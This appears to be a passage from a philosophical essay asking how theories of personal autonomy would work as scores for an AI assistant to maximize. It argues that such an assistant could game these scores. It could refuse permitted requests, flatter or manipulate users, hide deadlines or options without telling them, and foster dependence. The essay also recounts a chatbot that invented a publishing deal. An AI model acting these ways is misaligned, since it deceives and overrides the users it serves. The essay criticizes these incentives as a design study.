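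Christman explains this by saying that Abby and Irina can each accept themselves as the person who is acting, even if they don't like their lives, while Bernice can't. If he is right, finding out whether someone has lowered her hopes won't show an assistant whether she governs herself. The assistant could help her look for a description of herself that she can live with, as Christman says friends, carers and therapists sometimes do, but the easiest way to do that is to suggest a flattering label.

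### Five decisions

A content test gives a simple score, the share of a person's major choices that pass it:

C = (major choices that pass the content test) / (all her major choices).

Suppose a woman makes five major decisions in a year. She goes part-time at work, takes in her elderly mother and joins a church. She also gives up a nursing course because her husband dislikes coming home to an empty house, and signs her savings over to him because she thinks a wife shouldn't have money of her own. If these last two decisions fail the test, C is 3/5, or 0.6.

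The assistant could refuse to write to the college or fill in the bank's form, but she could do both herself in half an hour, which would leave C at 0.6. Refusal raises the score only if she can't manage without help, perhaps because she reads English poorly or has let the assistant handle her paperwork for years. An assistant that maximized C would therefore benefit from making its users dependent on it, and its refusals would most affect people with nobody else to ask.

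It could also talk her out of the preference. The opinion changes Hackenburg and colleagues measured mostly faded within months, but hers would only need to last until the college's deadline. The most effective argument might be that her husband would be proud to be married to a nurse. If it worked, she would stay on the course to please him, and her choice would pass even though she was as deferential as before.

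To prevent this, a designer could apply the test to her motives as well as her choices. This is closer to what strong substantive theorists intend, since they limit the preferences and values that a person can act on autonomously. But the assistant would then have to know why she is staying. The designer could also add other conditions to the content limit, so that a choice made under pressure fails whatever its content. This would remove the reward for crude manipulation, but only if the assistant or its designer could recognize the pressure.

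Removing the choice would work even better. If the assistant manages her calendar and bank account, it can avoid mentioning the deadline for leaving the course and set the account to require a second signature. She then makes three major decisions instead of five, all three pass, and C is 1, although she has less control over her life than before. The designer could count every blocked choice as a failure, but then a law against selling oneself into slavery would lower everyone's score.

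Knutzen describes a view on which slavery and brainwashing call for outsiders to intervene, but the Deferential Wife's voluntary subservience does not, though it may be unfortunate. Someone who holds this view has good reason to forbid the assistant to remove choices. That rule would have to be separate from the score, because the assistant scores highest by removing them.

### Trusting one's own judgment

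Weak substantive accounts add a condition about a person's attitude to herself. Trudy Govier draws on the experiences of women who, after rape or incest, tended to blame themselves and think less of their competence and judgment. She argues that autonomy requires self-trust, a sense of one's competence and worth that can survive criticism, because reflection is of little use to someone who doesn't trust her conclusions.

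Carolyn McLeod's main examples come from medicine. In one, Anna has a miscarriage at six weeks and can't make sense of how upset she is. McLeod traces this partly to other people's lack of sympathy, since they tend not to see so early a loss as a reason for grief and say things like "it was a blessing in disguise". McLeod defines self-trust as optimism about one's own competence and moral integrity. She also requires it to be justified, which it isn't when someone overestimates or underestimates what she can do.

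Benson describes a woman who is excitable, imaginative and passionate, and who sometimes has emotional outbursts in public. Her husband, a physician, treats her temperament as a sign of instability and calls her "hysterical". She trusts him, and the medical establishment shares his view, so she has good reason to believe she is unstable. She becomes helpless and disoriented and loses her sense of her own worth. Benson argues that she can still reason perfectly well but is no longer autonomous, because she has stopped regarding herself as competent to answer for what she does.

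An AI assistant could easily do what the husband did. People consult it partly because it seems to know what doctors know, and it may suggest a disorder to someone who only wanted to describe a quarrel. If she believes the suggestion, she will have the same respectable reasons for distrusting herself.

### Encouragement and flattery

To score self-trust, let t be how far a person trusts her judgment on some subject and c how good that judgment is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A designer who scores trust alone takes the average of t, which we can call T. A designer who follows McLeod counts trust only as far as it is justified, so each subject contributes the smaller of the two numbers:

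W = average of min(t, c).

Suppose a woman keeps the household accounts well but doubts herself (t = 0.3, c = 0.8). She is overconfident about her health (t = 0.7, c = 0.4), and she judges her friends about as well as she thinks she does (both 0.5). An assistant could flatter her until t is 0.9 on every subject, or give her honest feedback until t equals c. It could also combine honest feedback with teaching her enough about her health to raise her competence there to 0.7, with her trust rising to match. The last column of the table subtracts any excess of t over c from her score on each subject.

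| What the assistant does | Trust alone (T) | Justified trust (W) | Justified trust minus excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Flatters her | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Gives honest feedback | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gives honest feedback and teaches her | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Flattery scores highest by a wide margin if only trust counts. W is meant to reward justified trust, but flattery does as well on it as honest feedback, because flattery corrects her doubts about the accounts and W does not measure the false confidence it gives her about her health. Flattery lowers the score only when excess trust is penalized. Teaching scores highest on both measures of justified trust, but it takes much longer than praise.

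All this assumes that someone can measure c. An assistant can check her household accounts against the bank statements, and a doctor can check her beliefs about her health, but nobody has a standard for checking her judgment about whether to stay married. If the assistant uses its own opinion as the standard, W rewards it for making her confident where she agrees with it and doubtful where she doesn't.

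An assistant can affirm a person's worth more easily than her competence. If all people have equal moral worth, the assistant is always justified in telling her that she matters as much as anyone else. Equal worth does not by itself justify telling her that she deserves better than her colleagues, especially if the assistant tells them the same thing.

The designer must also decide whether self-trust is justified by the facts or by the person's evidence. The woman whose husband calls her hysterical has good evidence for distrusting herself, so an evidence-based score would rate her self-distrust as justified. McLeod's account avoids this result because it compares a person's self-trust with her actual competence.

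But self-trust may not address the oppressive norm. Stoljar objects that Benson's student may have the self-worth he requires, because she accepts the fashion industry's norms and considers herself capable of answering for her conduct by them. An assistant could raise her confidence by helping her defend her beauty routine, but she would still spend as much time and money on it. Likewise, the Deferential Wife could become more confident that deference is right.

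The strong and weak scores can also conflict. To raise C, the assistant might tell the woman with the nursing course that her wish to give it up isn't really her own. If she believes this, she has a new reason to doubt her judgment about everything else she wants.

### Governing oneself and choosing rightly

Benson mainly objects that Stoljar's account brings self-government too close to orthonomy, or being governed by what is right. He thinks a theory of autonomy should respect women's sense of their own authority even when they have absorbed harmful ideas about who they should be.

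Defenders of content limits can reply that the limits are narrow. On Hill's test, a person fails only by treating herself as less than an equal, so she could be cruel, lazy or wrong about nearly everything else and still pass. JoJo, the dictator's son, would pass. Babbitt can't make this reply as easily, because a person can act against her objective interests in many ways.

An assistant that used Hill's test would challenge a small number of requests, such as one for help drafting a promise of lifelong obedience. An assistant that judged choices by people's objective interests might also challenge smoking, risky sports, and low-paid work that someone loves.

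Even the narrow test excludes lives that some feminists want to defend. Friedman observes that traditionally subordinate lives often express values worth caring about without being slavish. Benson adds that many critics of feminine norms began by accepting them, and that a theory should leave room for women who criticize those norms from within. An assistant that talked such a woman out of the norms she was raised with might leave her less able to criticize them later.

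Another objection is that it is disrespectful to tell a competent woman that the life she endorses isn't her own choice. Stoljar and others reply that merely judging someone non-autonomous doesn't imply disrespect. That seems right, but an assistant that maximizes C would also act on the judgment, by refusing her requests, arguing with her or arranging matters without telling her, and the reply doesn't cover these actions.

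### Four identical letters

Sperry's *Dupes of Patriarchy* (2013) describes six ways a choice can be related to deformed desires, with different results for the person's autonomy. Sperry argues that Stoljar and Superson can't tell these cases apart because they judge from generalizations about women under oppression, when they would need to examine how each woman made her decision.

Suppose four women ask an assistant for help with the same letter, declining a promotion that would pay them more than their husbands earn. The first believes that a wife should never earn more. The second thinks that idea is nonsense but is afraid of what her husband will do if she accepts. The third never wanted the promotion and finds her husband's feelings a convenient excuse. The fourth grew up with the norm, argued about it for years with friends in her church, and has decided to keep it. A test based only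 on the choice would treat all four alike.

Stoljar could reply that her account defines what makes a preference non-autonomous, and that a preference can fit the definition even if an observer can't easily tell. This is a fair defense of a definition, but a score requires a number for each woman, so the assistant still needs a way to determine it.

Unlike a philosopher, an assistant can ask the women about their reasons. The frightened woman might then get advice about her safety, which she needs far more than an argument about equality. But she may not mention her fear in a chat that her husband could read. And if the assistant relies on what the women say about their reasoning, it moves toward the procedural or weakly substantive kind of account that Sperry prefers, in which the content of a choice doesn't settle whether it is autonomous.

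People who hear about such cases also tend to judge them quickly. *Adaptive Preferences*, a survey of lay opinion about a woman who endures domestic violence, found that respondents often attributed adaptive attitudes to her. An assistant trained on people's judgments of short descriptions may learn to attribute such attitudes to users it knows just as little about.

One assistant also talks to far more people than any friend or charity worker. Suppose it has ten million users, and each year 2 per cent of them make a choice that it classes as deformed. If it is wrong about one in ten of these, it works against 20,000 people who had good reasons for what they chose. Different friends make different mistakes, but the assistant would repeat the same mistake with all its users, and the people affected would probably share a religion, a region or an income level.

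In *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?*, Khader gives examples from development work. Outsiders see girls leaving school early to marry and try to raise their ambitions, but the girls may be leaving because of violence at school or because marriage offers more security than any job they could get. Some programmes have made things worse by refusing small loans to girls who left.

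Khader also asks why the girl's socialization should count against her autonomy when a boy's doesn't. A boy may absorb the idea that he must earn a living because he is male, just as a girl absorbs the idea that she shouldn't. Something is wrong with the girl's belief, but Khader doubts that she is less autonomous than the boy. An assistant that maximized C might question the girl's plans while helping the boy write his job application.

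### Preferences that make lives go badly

In *Adaptive Preferences and Procedural Autonomy*, Khader (2009) wants public institutions to respond to adaptive preferences but denies that these preferences show a lack of autonomy. She argues that treating them as failures of reflection picks out the wrong preferences and gives institutions poor guidance, and that institutions need a theory of the good instead. She grants that the reflection approach is tempting because it seems to separate adaptive preferences from others without any claim about how people should live.

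Ann Cudd summarizes Khader's definition of adaptive preferences in a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Khader's 2011 book, *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*. A preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and if we believe the person might change it after examining it and experiencing better conditions. Unlike Elster, Khader doesn't require the preference to form through an unconscious or irrational process. She keeps her idea of flourishing deliberately vague so that people can work out the details together.

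She lists three mistakes that outsiders make. They assume that someone's choice shows what she wants most, when she is only making the best of bad options. They overlook trade-offs that circumstances force on people. And they mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. H. E. Baber's *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) makes a point similar to the first, that critics who speak of adaptive preferences often rely on a questionable idea of what a preference is, since a woman can put up with her life and still prefer a better one.

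Khader's example of a forced trade-off is a woman who has unprotected sex with her husband despite the risk of HIV, because she fears losing his income and her physical safety if she refuses. An assistant maximizing C might urge her to stand up for herself, which could get her beaten. On Khader's view, the assistant should assume she has reasons and ask what they are. It could then help her find confidential testing, medicine that prevents infection, money of her own, and a safe place to go. When someone's choice is reasonable given her options, Khader thinks interventions should change only the conditions she chooses under. But Khader is writing about public institutions, which can open clinics, while a chat assistant can often only direct people to existing ones.

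Cudd objects that Khader draws a conclusion about what autonomy is from premises about how to treat people. Even if it is wrong or useless to tell women to abandon their cultures' values, it doesn't follow that their preferences are autonomous. This is a convincing argument about the definition of autonomy. It is weaker against Khader's view as advice to a designer, who needs to know how people would fare if a powerful system treated their preferences as not their own.

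Khader's worry about paternalism adds to the case. Khader's 2020 article *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* distinguishes autonomy as an ideal of character from autonomy as a limit on paternalism. An assistant that used one substantive account for both purposes would see the most room for improvement in the people who scored lowest on it, and would have the least reason not to interfere with them.

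Under Khader's alternative, the assistant would instead promote flourishing and treat people's authority over their own lives as a limit. It would also have to work out with each user what flourishing means for her. Khader admits that her approach has trouble with people who really don't prefer to flourish. Cudd suggests asking whether their choices also harm others by reinforcing oppression. If a mother is content never to have learned to read and wants help writing a letter to withdraw her daughter from school, the assistant can respect what she wants for herself and still decline to write it.

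## Having enough worthwhile options

Khader often favors improving a person's options rather than changing her preferences. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gives a further reason to improve options. He holds that nobody can lead an autonomous life without an adequate range of them. A person may reason well, approve of her motives and trust her own judgment, and still not govern her life because she has too little to decide.

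### The pit and the island

Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit and will spend the rest of his life there. He has enough food and water. He can decide whether to eat now or later and which ear to scratch, but nothing he decides makes much difference. Raz also imagines a woman on a desert island where a wild animal constantly hunts her. Any mistake could kill her, so she can think about nothing except staying alive. Raz thinks an autonomous person needs a mixture of large and small choices, and enough safety to consider them.

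The man lacks control even if nobody pushed him. Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, takes the case to show that bad luck can deprive someone of control as thoroughly as another person can. He adds a case of good luck, in which someone has no say in how her life goes, but it happens to be the life she would have chosen. She would fully endorse her life despite having done nothing to shape it.

Susan Brison applies a similar condition to single choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people are less autonomous when they lack an adequate range of significant options, and that their society largely determines which options they have. If the only employer in a woman's town won't hire women, an AI assistant could perfect her reasoning about careers without making her choice to stay at home any more autonomous.

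Christman and others disagree, treating options only as something that helps a self-governing person to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a compromise in which the woman is autonomous either way, but more robustly so when she can act on her values. This is sensible as a definition, but a designer still has to decide how much of the assistant's effort should go to the woman and how much to the town.

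Raz bases his test for an adequate range of options on people's innate drives to move about, use their senses, imagine things, feel affection and occupy their minds. People need options that let them exercise all these capacities throughout their lives, or decline to develop any of them. Wall objects that the Old Order Amish seem to pass this test, although their community hardly encourages people to choose their own way of life.

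He also objects that people need different options. A man who has built his life around a family farm needs family farming to remain possible, and a list of options that would suit anybody doesn't help him if the farms go out of business. Wall calls the options a person has built his life around "vital". An assistant would have to know what a user has already committed herself to in order to identify her vital options.

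### Options not worth having

Raz claims that autonomy is valuable only when a person uses it in pursuit of the good, so the ideal requires only that morally acceptable options be available. If he is right, morally bad options add nothing to the value of a person's autonomy, and an assistant could ignore them when scoring that person's options.

The claim that more options don't always help a person is most plausible when the added options are worthless. Raz considers someone who wants to count pebbles on a beach because he wrongly believes it is worth doing. The chance to count them doesn't serve his interests. Wall largely agrees, though he thinks turning down a worthless option can be an exercise of autonomy. Once a person has plenty of good options, more worthless ones don't help her.

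Options that involve treating other people badly are harder to assess. Wall discusses Bernard Williams's example of the painter Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Polynesia. Wall thinks Gauguin's autonomy gave him an interest in being able to go, even though leaving was wrong. But an interest in an option isn't a claim on other people to provide it. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* likewise concludes that Raz's claims about bad options are too strong. An AI assistant could apply Wall's distinction by counting leaving among Gauguin's options but refusing to help him hide money from his wife.

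### Why three axioms lead to counting

Economists have tried to compare sets of options without asking which options are good. Much of this work starts from a result that Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proved in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. Write A ≽ B for "set A offers at least as much freedom of choice as set B", A ~ B for equal freedom, and A ≻ B for more. The sets are finite and non-empty, and the relation is reflexive and transitive. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, states their three axioms as follows.

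- *No choice.* {x} ~ {y} for any options x and y. A set with one option offers no choice, so all such sets are equal.
- *Strict monotonicity.* {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. Two options offer more freedom than one.
- *Independence.* If z is in neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A with z added ≽ B with z added. Adding the same new option to both sets doesn't change their ranking.

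Together the axioms imply that A ≽ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

The proof first shows that sets of the same size offer equal freedom. For example, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} differ in one member. By the no-choice axiom, {a} ~ {b}. Independence lets us add c and then d to both sides, which gives {a, c, d} ~ {b, c, d}. So replacing one option with another never changes the amount of freedom, and by replacing options one at a time we can turn any set into any other set of the same size. The proof then shows that a larger set always offers more freedom. Strict monotonicity gives {a, b} ≻ {a}, and independence again lets us add c, d and so on to both sides, so adding any option increases freedom.

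Suppose one traveller can reach the next city by train, red bus or plane, and another by red bus, blue bus or green bus. By the no-choice axiom, {train} ~ {blue bus} and {plane} ~ {green bus}. Replacing the train with the blue bus and the plane with the green bus turns the first set into the second. According to the theorem, the travellers have equal freedom of choice, although the second can only go by bus.

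Pattanaik and Xu called counting options a "naive principle". Van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they regarded the theorem as close to an impossibility result and suggested giving up independence. In their example, adding a red car to a set containing only a train gives a traveller a real alternative, but adding it to a set containing only a blue car just gives him a choice of color.

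Counting options is an even worse target than the bus example suggests. The man in the pit can scratch his left ear, his right ear or both, at any minute of the day, so by count he has more options than a woman choosing between two careers. An assistant that maximized the number of options could reach a high count by offering its users forty versions of the same holiday.

### Measuring difference and worth

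One way to fix this, which Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000, is to group similar options and count the groups. The three buses then form one group. But someone has to decide which options are similar, and each pair counts as either similar or not. Van Hees objects that a blue train and a red bus would therefore offer as much choice as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

Klemisch-Ahlert's *Freedom of choice* (1993) compares sets of options by the range they cover. If we plot each way of travelling by price and speed, the train, bus and plane form a triangle, while the identical buses share a point. The designer has to choose which features to plot and how to scale them. On this measure, people who may express only the most extreme political opinions have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between. Van Hees finds this odd, but Klemisch-Ahlert accepts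 it.

Van Hees also tried to measure difference by distance and found that reasonable rules contradict each other. Under the first rule, if two sets offer equal freedom, a new option adds more to the set it is further from, measured to the nearest member. Under the second, a set already ahead stays ahead if the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set. For example, suppose holidays can last one, two, three or four weeks, and the sets {1} and {4} offer equal freedom. Adding the three-week holiday to both puts {1, 3} ahead of {3, 4}, because three is further from one than from four. Adding the two-week holiday then leaves {1, 2, 3} ahead of {2, 3, 4}, because two is one week from the nearest member of each pair. But adding the two-week holiday first and the three-week holiday second puts {2, 3, 4} ahead of {1, 2, 3} by the same reasoning.

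Other measures consider how good the options are. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) describes a ranking that compares only the best option in each set, which suits people who care about what they end up with and not about having had a choice. An assistant maximizing this measure could find the best option and delete the others. The paper also describes a ranking for people who value flexibility because their preferences may change before they choose. This ranking gives the assistant a reason to keep alternatives open, but the assistant has to predict what the user might come to want.

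A designer could combine difference and worth by giving each option a value from 0 to 1, grouping similar options, and adding up the best value in each group:

O = sum over groups of (value of the best option in the group).

If the train is worth 0.8, a bus 0.6 and the plane 0.5, the measures compare like this.

| Measure | Train, bus, plane | Three buses | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
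| Number of options | 3 | 3 | What counts as one option |
| Number of groups | 3 | 1 | Which options are similar |
| Range | A triangle | A point | Which features matter, and on what scale |
| Best option | 0.8 | 0.6 | How good each option is |
| O | 1.9 | 0.6 | Which options are similar, and how good each is |

O gives worthless options no weight and gives the man in the pit a score close to zero. It is the nearest of the five to Raz's condition, but its score depends on who assigns values to the options. Wall thinks the quality of an option set depends on how good the options are and how good they seem to the person. If the designer uses only the person's opinion, the assistant can raise O by praising a dull job until she thinks well of it. A designer who uses only his own opinion decides for her what is worth doing with her life.

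*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) defines a person's freedom as the set of "functionings" open to her, meaning the things she could do or be with her resources, abilities and social conditions. The set includes only functionings relevant to some plausible life plan she might adopt. The three buses would probably provide one functioning, getting to the city. The designer still has to judge which life plans are plausible, but doesn't have to rank them.

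### When to add an option and when to remove one

Adding an option can affect a person's score in several ways. Let g be what the new option contributes by itself, and m the change it makes to the value of her other options. Let p be the chance that she takes it, and L the amount of later score she loses if she does. Then the total effect is

Δ = g + m − pL.

If Δ is positive, an assistant that maximizes the score should add the option, and if Δ is negative it should remove it.

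If a good option leaves everything else as it was, Δ equals g, so the assistant should add it. Learning to read is even better, because it opens more options than it closes, so L is negative. If a worthless option affects nothing else, Δ is zero. But worthless options usually do a little harm, because someone who has to look through fifty bad flats may miss the good one, which makes m negative.

Some choices destroy a person's later options. John Stuart Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself into slavery. We respect people's choices for the sake of their liberty, and this man would give up all further use of his. Mill objects that the man will have no choices afterwards, whereas accounts that limit the content of choices object that he wants something subservient.

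Suppose an assistant adds up a woman's yearly O over the next forty years, and she can expect 5 a year. Someone offers her a slavery contract that she must accept or refuse this year. The offer can add at most 1 to the total, because no option is worth more than that. If she accepts, she loses 5 × 40 = 200. Even a 1 per cent chance of her accepting means an expected loss of 2, so the assistant should remove the offer.

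Unfortunately, the same calculation counts against marriage. Suppose she receives a proposal that she must also answer this year, and that marriage would close off slightly more options than it opened, reducing her yearly score from 5 to 4.5. Over forty years she would lose 20 points. If there is an even chance that she says yes, the expected loss is 10, so the assistant would prefer that she never receive the proposal.

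Almost every decision rules out some option, so an assistant that maximized O would encourage people to keep postponing decisions. It could keep the Deferential Wife's job offer open by delaying her letter. Wall argues that people must be able to rule out some of their options, because making binding commitments is an important way of leading a life on one's own terms.

Raz's requirement of an adequate range suggests a better score. Suppose 3 a year is enough, and the assistant counts nothing above 3. Marriage then doesn't lower the score, because 4.5 is still more than enough, but slavery lowers it by 3 × 40 = 120. This matches Wall's distinction between an equal marriage, which leaves both partners with sufficient options, and the polygamous marriages that Mill thought enslaved women. But the assistant gets no credit for improving the options of someone who already has enough, and Wall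 notes that an adequate set can often be better. Any weight the designer gives to options above the threshold brings back some of the bias against commitment.

Some options reduce the value of the others just by being available. In "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982), Gerald Dworkin argues that having an option can make a person responsible for not taking it, and that other people may then press her to choose as they think she should. Suppose a firm starts letting its staff answer messages on holiday. Silence used to mean only that someone was away, but now it can look like a lack of commitment. If an employee has ten ways of spending her holiday and each is worth 0.1 less because she feels she ought to be working, the total loss is 1, so m is −1, which cancels the most that any new option could add.

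An AI assistant that drafts decent replies in seconds can take away every user's excuse that they haven't had time to write. A user who switches it off doesn't get the excuse back, because her friends know she could switch it on again. Her own assistant can't remove the option of replying quickly for her. The people she deals with would have to stop expecting quick replies.

### Locks that people ask for

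Wall also discusses enticing options, which people tend to take once they are available, including some who had firmly planned not to. His extreme example is the song of the Sirens, which nobody can resist. An online casino may be an enticing option for someone trying to stop gambling. For her, p and L are both high, and O rises if the casino disappears from her phone.

The score rises by the same amount whether she asks her assistant to block the casino or it does so without telling her, because the score depends only on the options she ends up with. In the first case she has used her option to restrict herself, but in the second the assistant has taken an option away, and she can't object because she doesn't know. As with the content test, the designer needs a separate rule against removing options, with an exception for those the user asks the assistant to remove.

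Voluntary restrictions can help people save, though many people decline them. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports a field experiment with a bank in the Philippines. The bank's new savings account let customers choose a date or an amount, and then stopped them withdrawing their money until they reached it. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former customers and offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Only 202, or 28.4 per cent, opened one. After twelve months, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among people assigned to receive the offer, including those who declined it, than in the control group.

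The experiment measured savings, not autonomy, but it gives a designer good reason to offer locks. The bank locked money only for people who had asked for this. Locking all 710 accounts might have raised total savings further, but 508 of those people had declined the offer. Some may have needed the money for a sick relative or a bad harvest, and the bank had no easy way to know.

A request is weaker evidence when someone else is behind it. If the Deferential Wife asks her assistant to hide job advertisements because her husband dislikes them, the restriction helps him control her. The terms of a restriction also matter. The savers chose when their restriction would end, whereas an assistant that kept hiding a casino, or jobs, for years after a single request might be acting on a preference its user no longer has.

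### The options a person sees

Forbidding an assistant to remove options doesn't settle which options it should mention. Suppose forty courses are open to a school-leaver and her assistant recommends three. All forty are still open, but she can't choose any of the other thirty-seven if she never hears of them. London and Heidari count information about available jobs as a resource for this reason.

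In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) argues that the way AI systems rank paths, format options and give advice makes some futures seem desirable and within reach while others recede from view. Ji draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting, drifting and converting. A person opts when she faces a life-changing decision as her own and knows what she is giving up. She drifts when she becomes committed through a series of small steps without noticing, and converts when something pushes her into new values before she can resist. Ji worries that people can drift or convert while appearing to themselves and everyone else to be opting, even when they have plenty of options.

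Ji describes a man who saw more options than he really had. A security guard in Guangdong wrote poems, and a chatbot praised them for months. It claimed to be negotiating a publishing contract with a 100,000-yuan advance and told him to meet an agent at a real address in his town. No agent came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. The school-leaver has the opposite problem, because she has more options than she sees. The guard found out when nobody turned up, but no similar event would show her what she had missed.

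Teachers, newspapers and shop windows have always selected what people see. But everyone who passes a shop window sees the same display, and a customer who wants something else can go to another shop. An assistant selects separately for each person, in private, and often presents the selection as advice suited to her. If she asks what else there is, the same assistant selects the answer. If it also estimates her O, it both chooses the options and counts them.

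The designer must then decide which options the score counts. If it counts every option that exists, the assistant can leave most of them unmentioned without lowering its score. If it counts only those she has seen, the assistant will show her all forty, perhaps in a list so long that she picks the one at the top. The designer could instead reward the assistant for the share of worthwhile courses that she can name a week later. That would at least test whether she has taken them in, but she may care about only four of them.

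Ji's paper, which argues from cases rather than measurements, proposes three remedies. "Existential honesty" requires a system to disclose what it can't predict, what values lie behind its advice and which futures the advice makes less visible. "Ecological rationality" requires it to allow for people's circumstances, since a user with no other adviser may treat a recommendation as her only guide. "Counterfactual reparation" requires institutions to record the assumptions behind advice and to help people return to paths it steered them away from.

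The records are the most practical of these proposals because an outsider could use them to check for omissions. The outsider could compare the courses an assistant mentioned with an independent list, and see whether two school-leavers with the same grades heard about different courses because one had said that her father was a plumber.

Such a check has to use a list from before the assistant came into use. Suppose a region has forty courses and most school-leavers take one of the three that the assistant recommends. The others will lose students and some will close, including to people who found them without an assistant. If twenty close, the share of existing courses that the assistant mentions doubles from 3/40 to 3/20, even though it mentions no more courses than before.

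## Relational accounts: power, recognition and answerability

A person's options depend partly on what other people do. For example, courses close when other school-leavers stop taking them. Relational accounts give other people a larger role in autonomy than affecting her options. On causal accounts, they help develop, or they damage, her capacity to govern herself. For Marina Oshana, self-government consists partly in not being in other people's power. On dialogical accounts, it consists in being ready to answer to them.

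### Ties that build a capacity

Annette Baier calls people "second persons", heirs to the people who formed and cared for them. Jennifer Nedelsky writes that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships". Marilyn Friedman, whose account centers on reflection, adds that relationships can supply role models and confidence but can also stunt the capacity to reflect.

These are claims about causes, so the score is a measure K of the person's own capacity, and relationships matter only for what they do to K. Let h be the hours a week she spends on relationship i, and β the points that each hour adds to her capacity. The weekly change is

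ΔK = Σ β_i h_i.

Suppose a woman has ten free hours a week. She spends four with her sister, gaining 1 point an hour, and three in a study group, gaining 2 points an hour. The group meets for at most three hours a week. She spends her last three hours with a boyfriend who corrects everything she says, and loses 2 points an hour. Her weekly change is 4 + 6 − 6 = 4 points.

An assistant that maximizes K would encourage the study group and try to end her relationship with her boyfriend, even if she loves him, because the score doesn't include love. If an hour with the assistant is worth 3 points, the highest-scoring week is ten hours with the assistant and none with her sister, for a gain of 30.

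This assumes that the tenth hour with the assistant is worth as much as the first. If each further hour is instead worth half a point less than the one before, the fifth is worth 1 point, the same as an hour with her sister. She can then do no better than four hours with the assistant, three in the study group and three with her sister. She still spends no time with her boyfriend, but she loses only one hour with her sister.

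How much human contact such an assistant displaces is therefore an empirical question, and comparing heavy and light users won't answer it. Heavy users may see fewer people because the assistant takes up their time, or they may have turned to it because they already saw few people. Researchers would have to randomly assign people to an ordinary assistant, one that suggests people to talk to, or no assistant, and follow them long enough to see friendships lapse. They should record how much time participants spend with others and whom they would ask for help, and test how well participants think through a decision without the assistant, because a person can do well with it and learn nothing.

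Even a good result would not reassure everyone. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of 102 papers on human–computer interaction, lists people's capacity for relationships as one of four areas of ethical risk when AI becomes involved in their sense of self. K would show damage to that capacity only if the damage also made her worse at reflecting.

### Power over one's own affairs

Oshana thinks a capacity, however well developed, is not enough for autonomy. A feudal serf may reflect clearly and be content under the lord's protection, but the lord controls the general and routine aspects of the serf's life, so on her account the serf isn't autonomous. She says the same of a contented slave who knowingly and freely chose bondage. Lee (2023) explains in *Relational approaches to personal autonomy* that for Oshana an autonomous person must have the power to do otherwise. The slave lacks this power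 even if the master never punishes anyone.

Oshana's most detailed example is "Taliban Woman". This woman is not allowed to support herself financially, and she has no legal custody of her children and no say in their schooling. She can travel only with a male relative's company and permission, and she expects swift, harsh punishment for any show of independence. Oshana holds that she isn't autonomous even if she endorses all of this. Oshana also thinks Hill's Deferential Wife lacks autonomy because she is in fact subservient, regardless of her wish to be.

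To turn this into a score, let p be how far a person could settle a matter against the wishes of whoever else has control over it, from 0 to 1, and let w be the weight of that matter in her life, with the weights adding up to 1:

P = Σ w_j p_j.

The table gives invented figures for a married woman with five matters of equal weight. The assistant helps her open her own account with some savings in it and persuades her husband to put the house in both their names.

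| Matter | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Home | 0 | 0.5 |
| Work | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Travel | 1 | 1 |
| Children | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| P | 0.44 | 0.64 |

P rises by 0.2 although the woman has changed none of her opinions and may never spend the money. Persuading her husband to give her more housekeeping money would not have raised P, because he could stop at any time. An assistant that maximized P would therefore prefer deeds, contracts and court orders to voluntary generosity.

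An AI that promoted relational autonomy would also try to influence people who aren't its users. Rebekah Johnston criticizes what she calls the damage model of oppression, which looks for an injury in the oppressed person. She holds that the trouble is often a social status, such as being someone whom others can harass without consequence. Confidence training doesn't change that status. An assistant following Johnston would help a woman whose manager harasses her to document what he does, find others he has harassed, and put pressure on the firm to dismiss him.

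An assistant could also raise the score without her knowledge, because the score depends on what she could do. Serene Khader describes a girl whom sexism had excluded from an advanced mathematics class, but who ends up taking it because she got the room number wrong. Accounts that count opportunities as part of autonomy seem to imply that she exercised her autonomy by taking the class, which is odd because she never meant to be there. An assistant could produce the same result by giving her the wrong room number.

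### The assistant as lord of the manor

Suppose the woman hands her affairs to the assistant. It pays the bills, negotiates with the bank, books her travel and chooses the children's activities. It does all this better than she or her husband did, and she is content, as the serf was.

By Oshana's standard, her autonomy depends on whether she could do otherwise. If the assistant holds the passwords and the only records, and she no longer knows what she owes or to whom, she can't easily overrule it. The company behind the assistant can raise its price, change how it behaves or withdraw it, and has this power over her even if it never uses it. If the designer counts only her husband, the bank and the state as able to overrule her, handing everything to the assistant gives her the highest possible P. Counting the assistant and the company as well may put her P below the 0.44 she started with.

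In *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) analyzed 90 papers on technology for disabled people and found that researchers tended to equate autonomy with doing things without help. They propose asking instead whether people get to decide when to manage alone and when to accept help, and on whose terms. In their sense, a person is dependent when someone else imposes the terms, whether she is alone with a machine or has people assisting her.

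A blind man who has an assistant read his post every morning isn't dependent in this sense, because he could ask a neighbor instead. A woman whose town hall has closed its help desk and left her with only a chatbot is dependent, even though she now fills in her forms without anyone's help.

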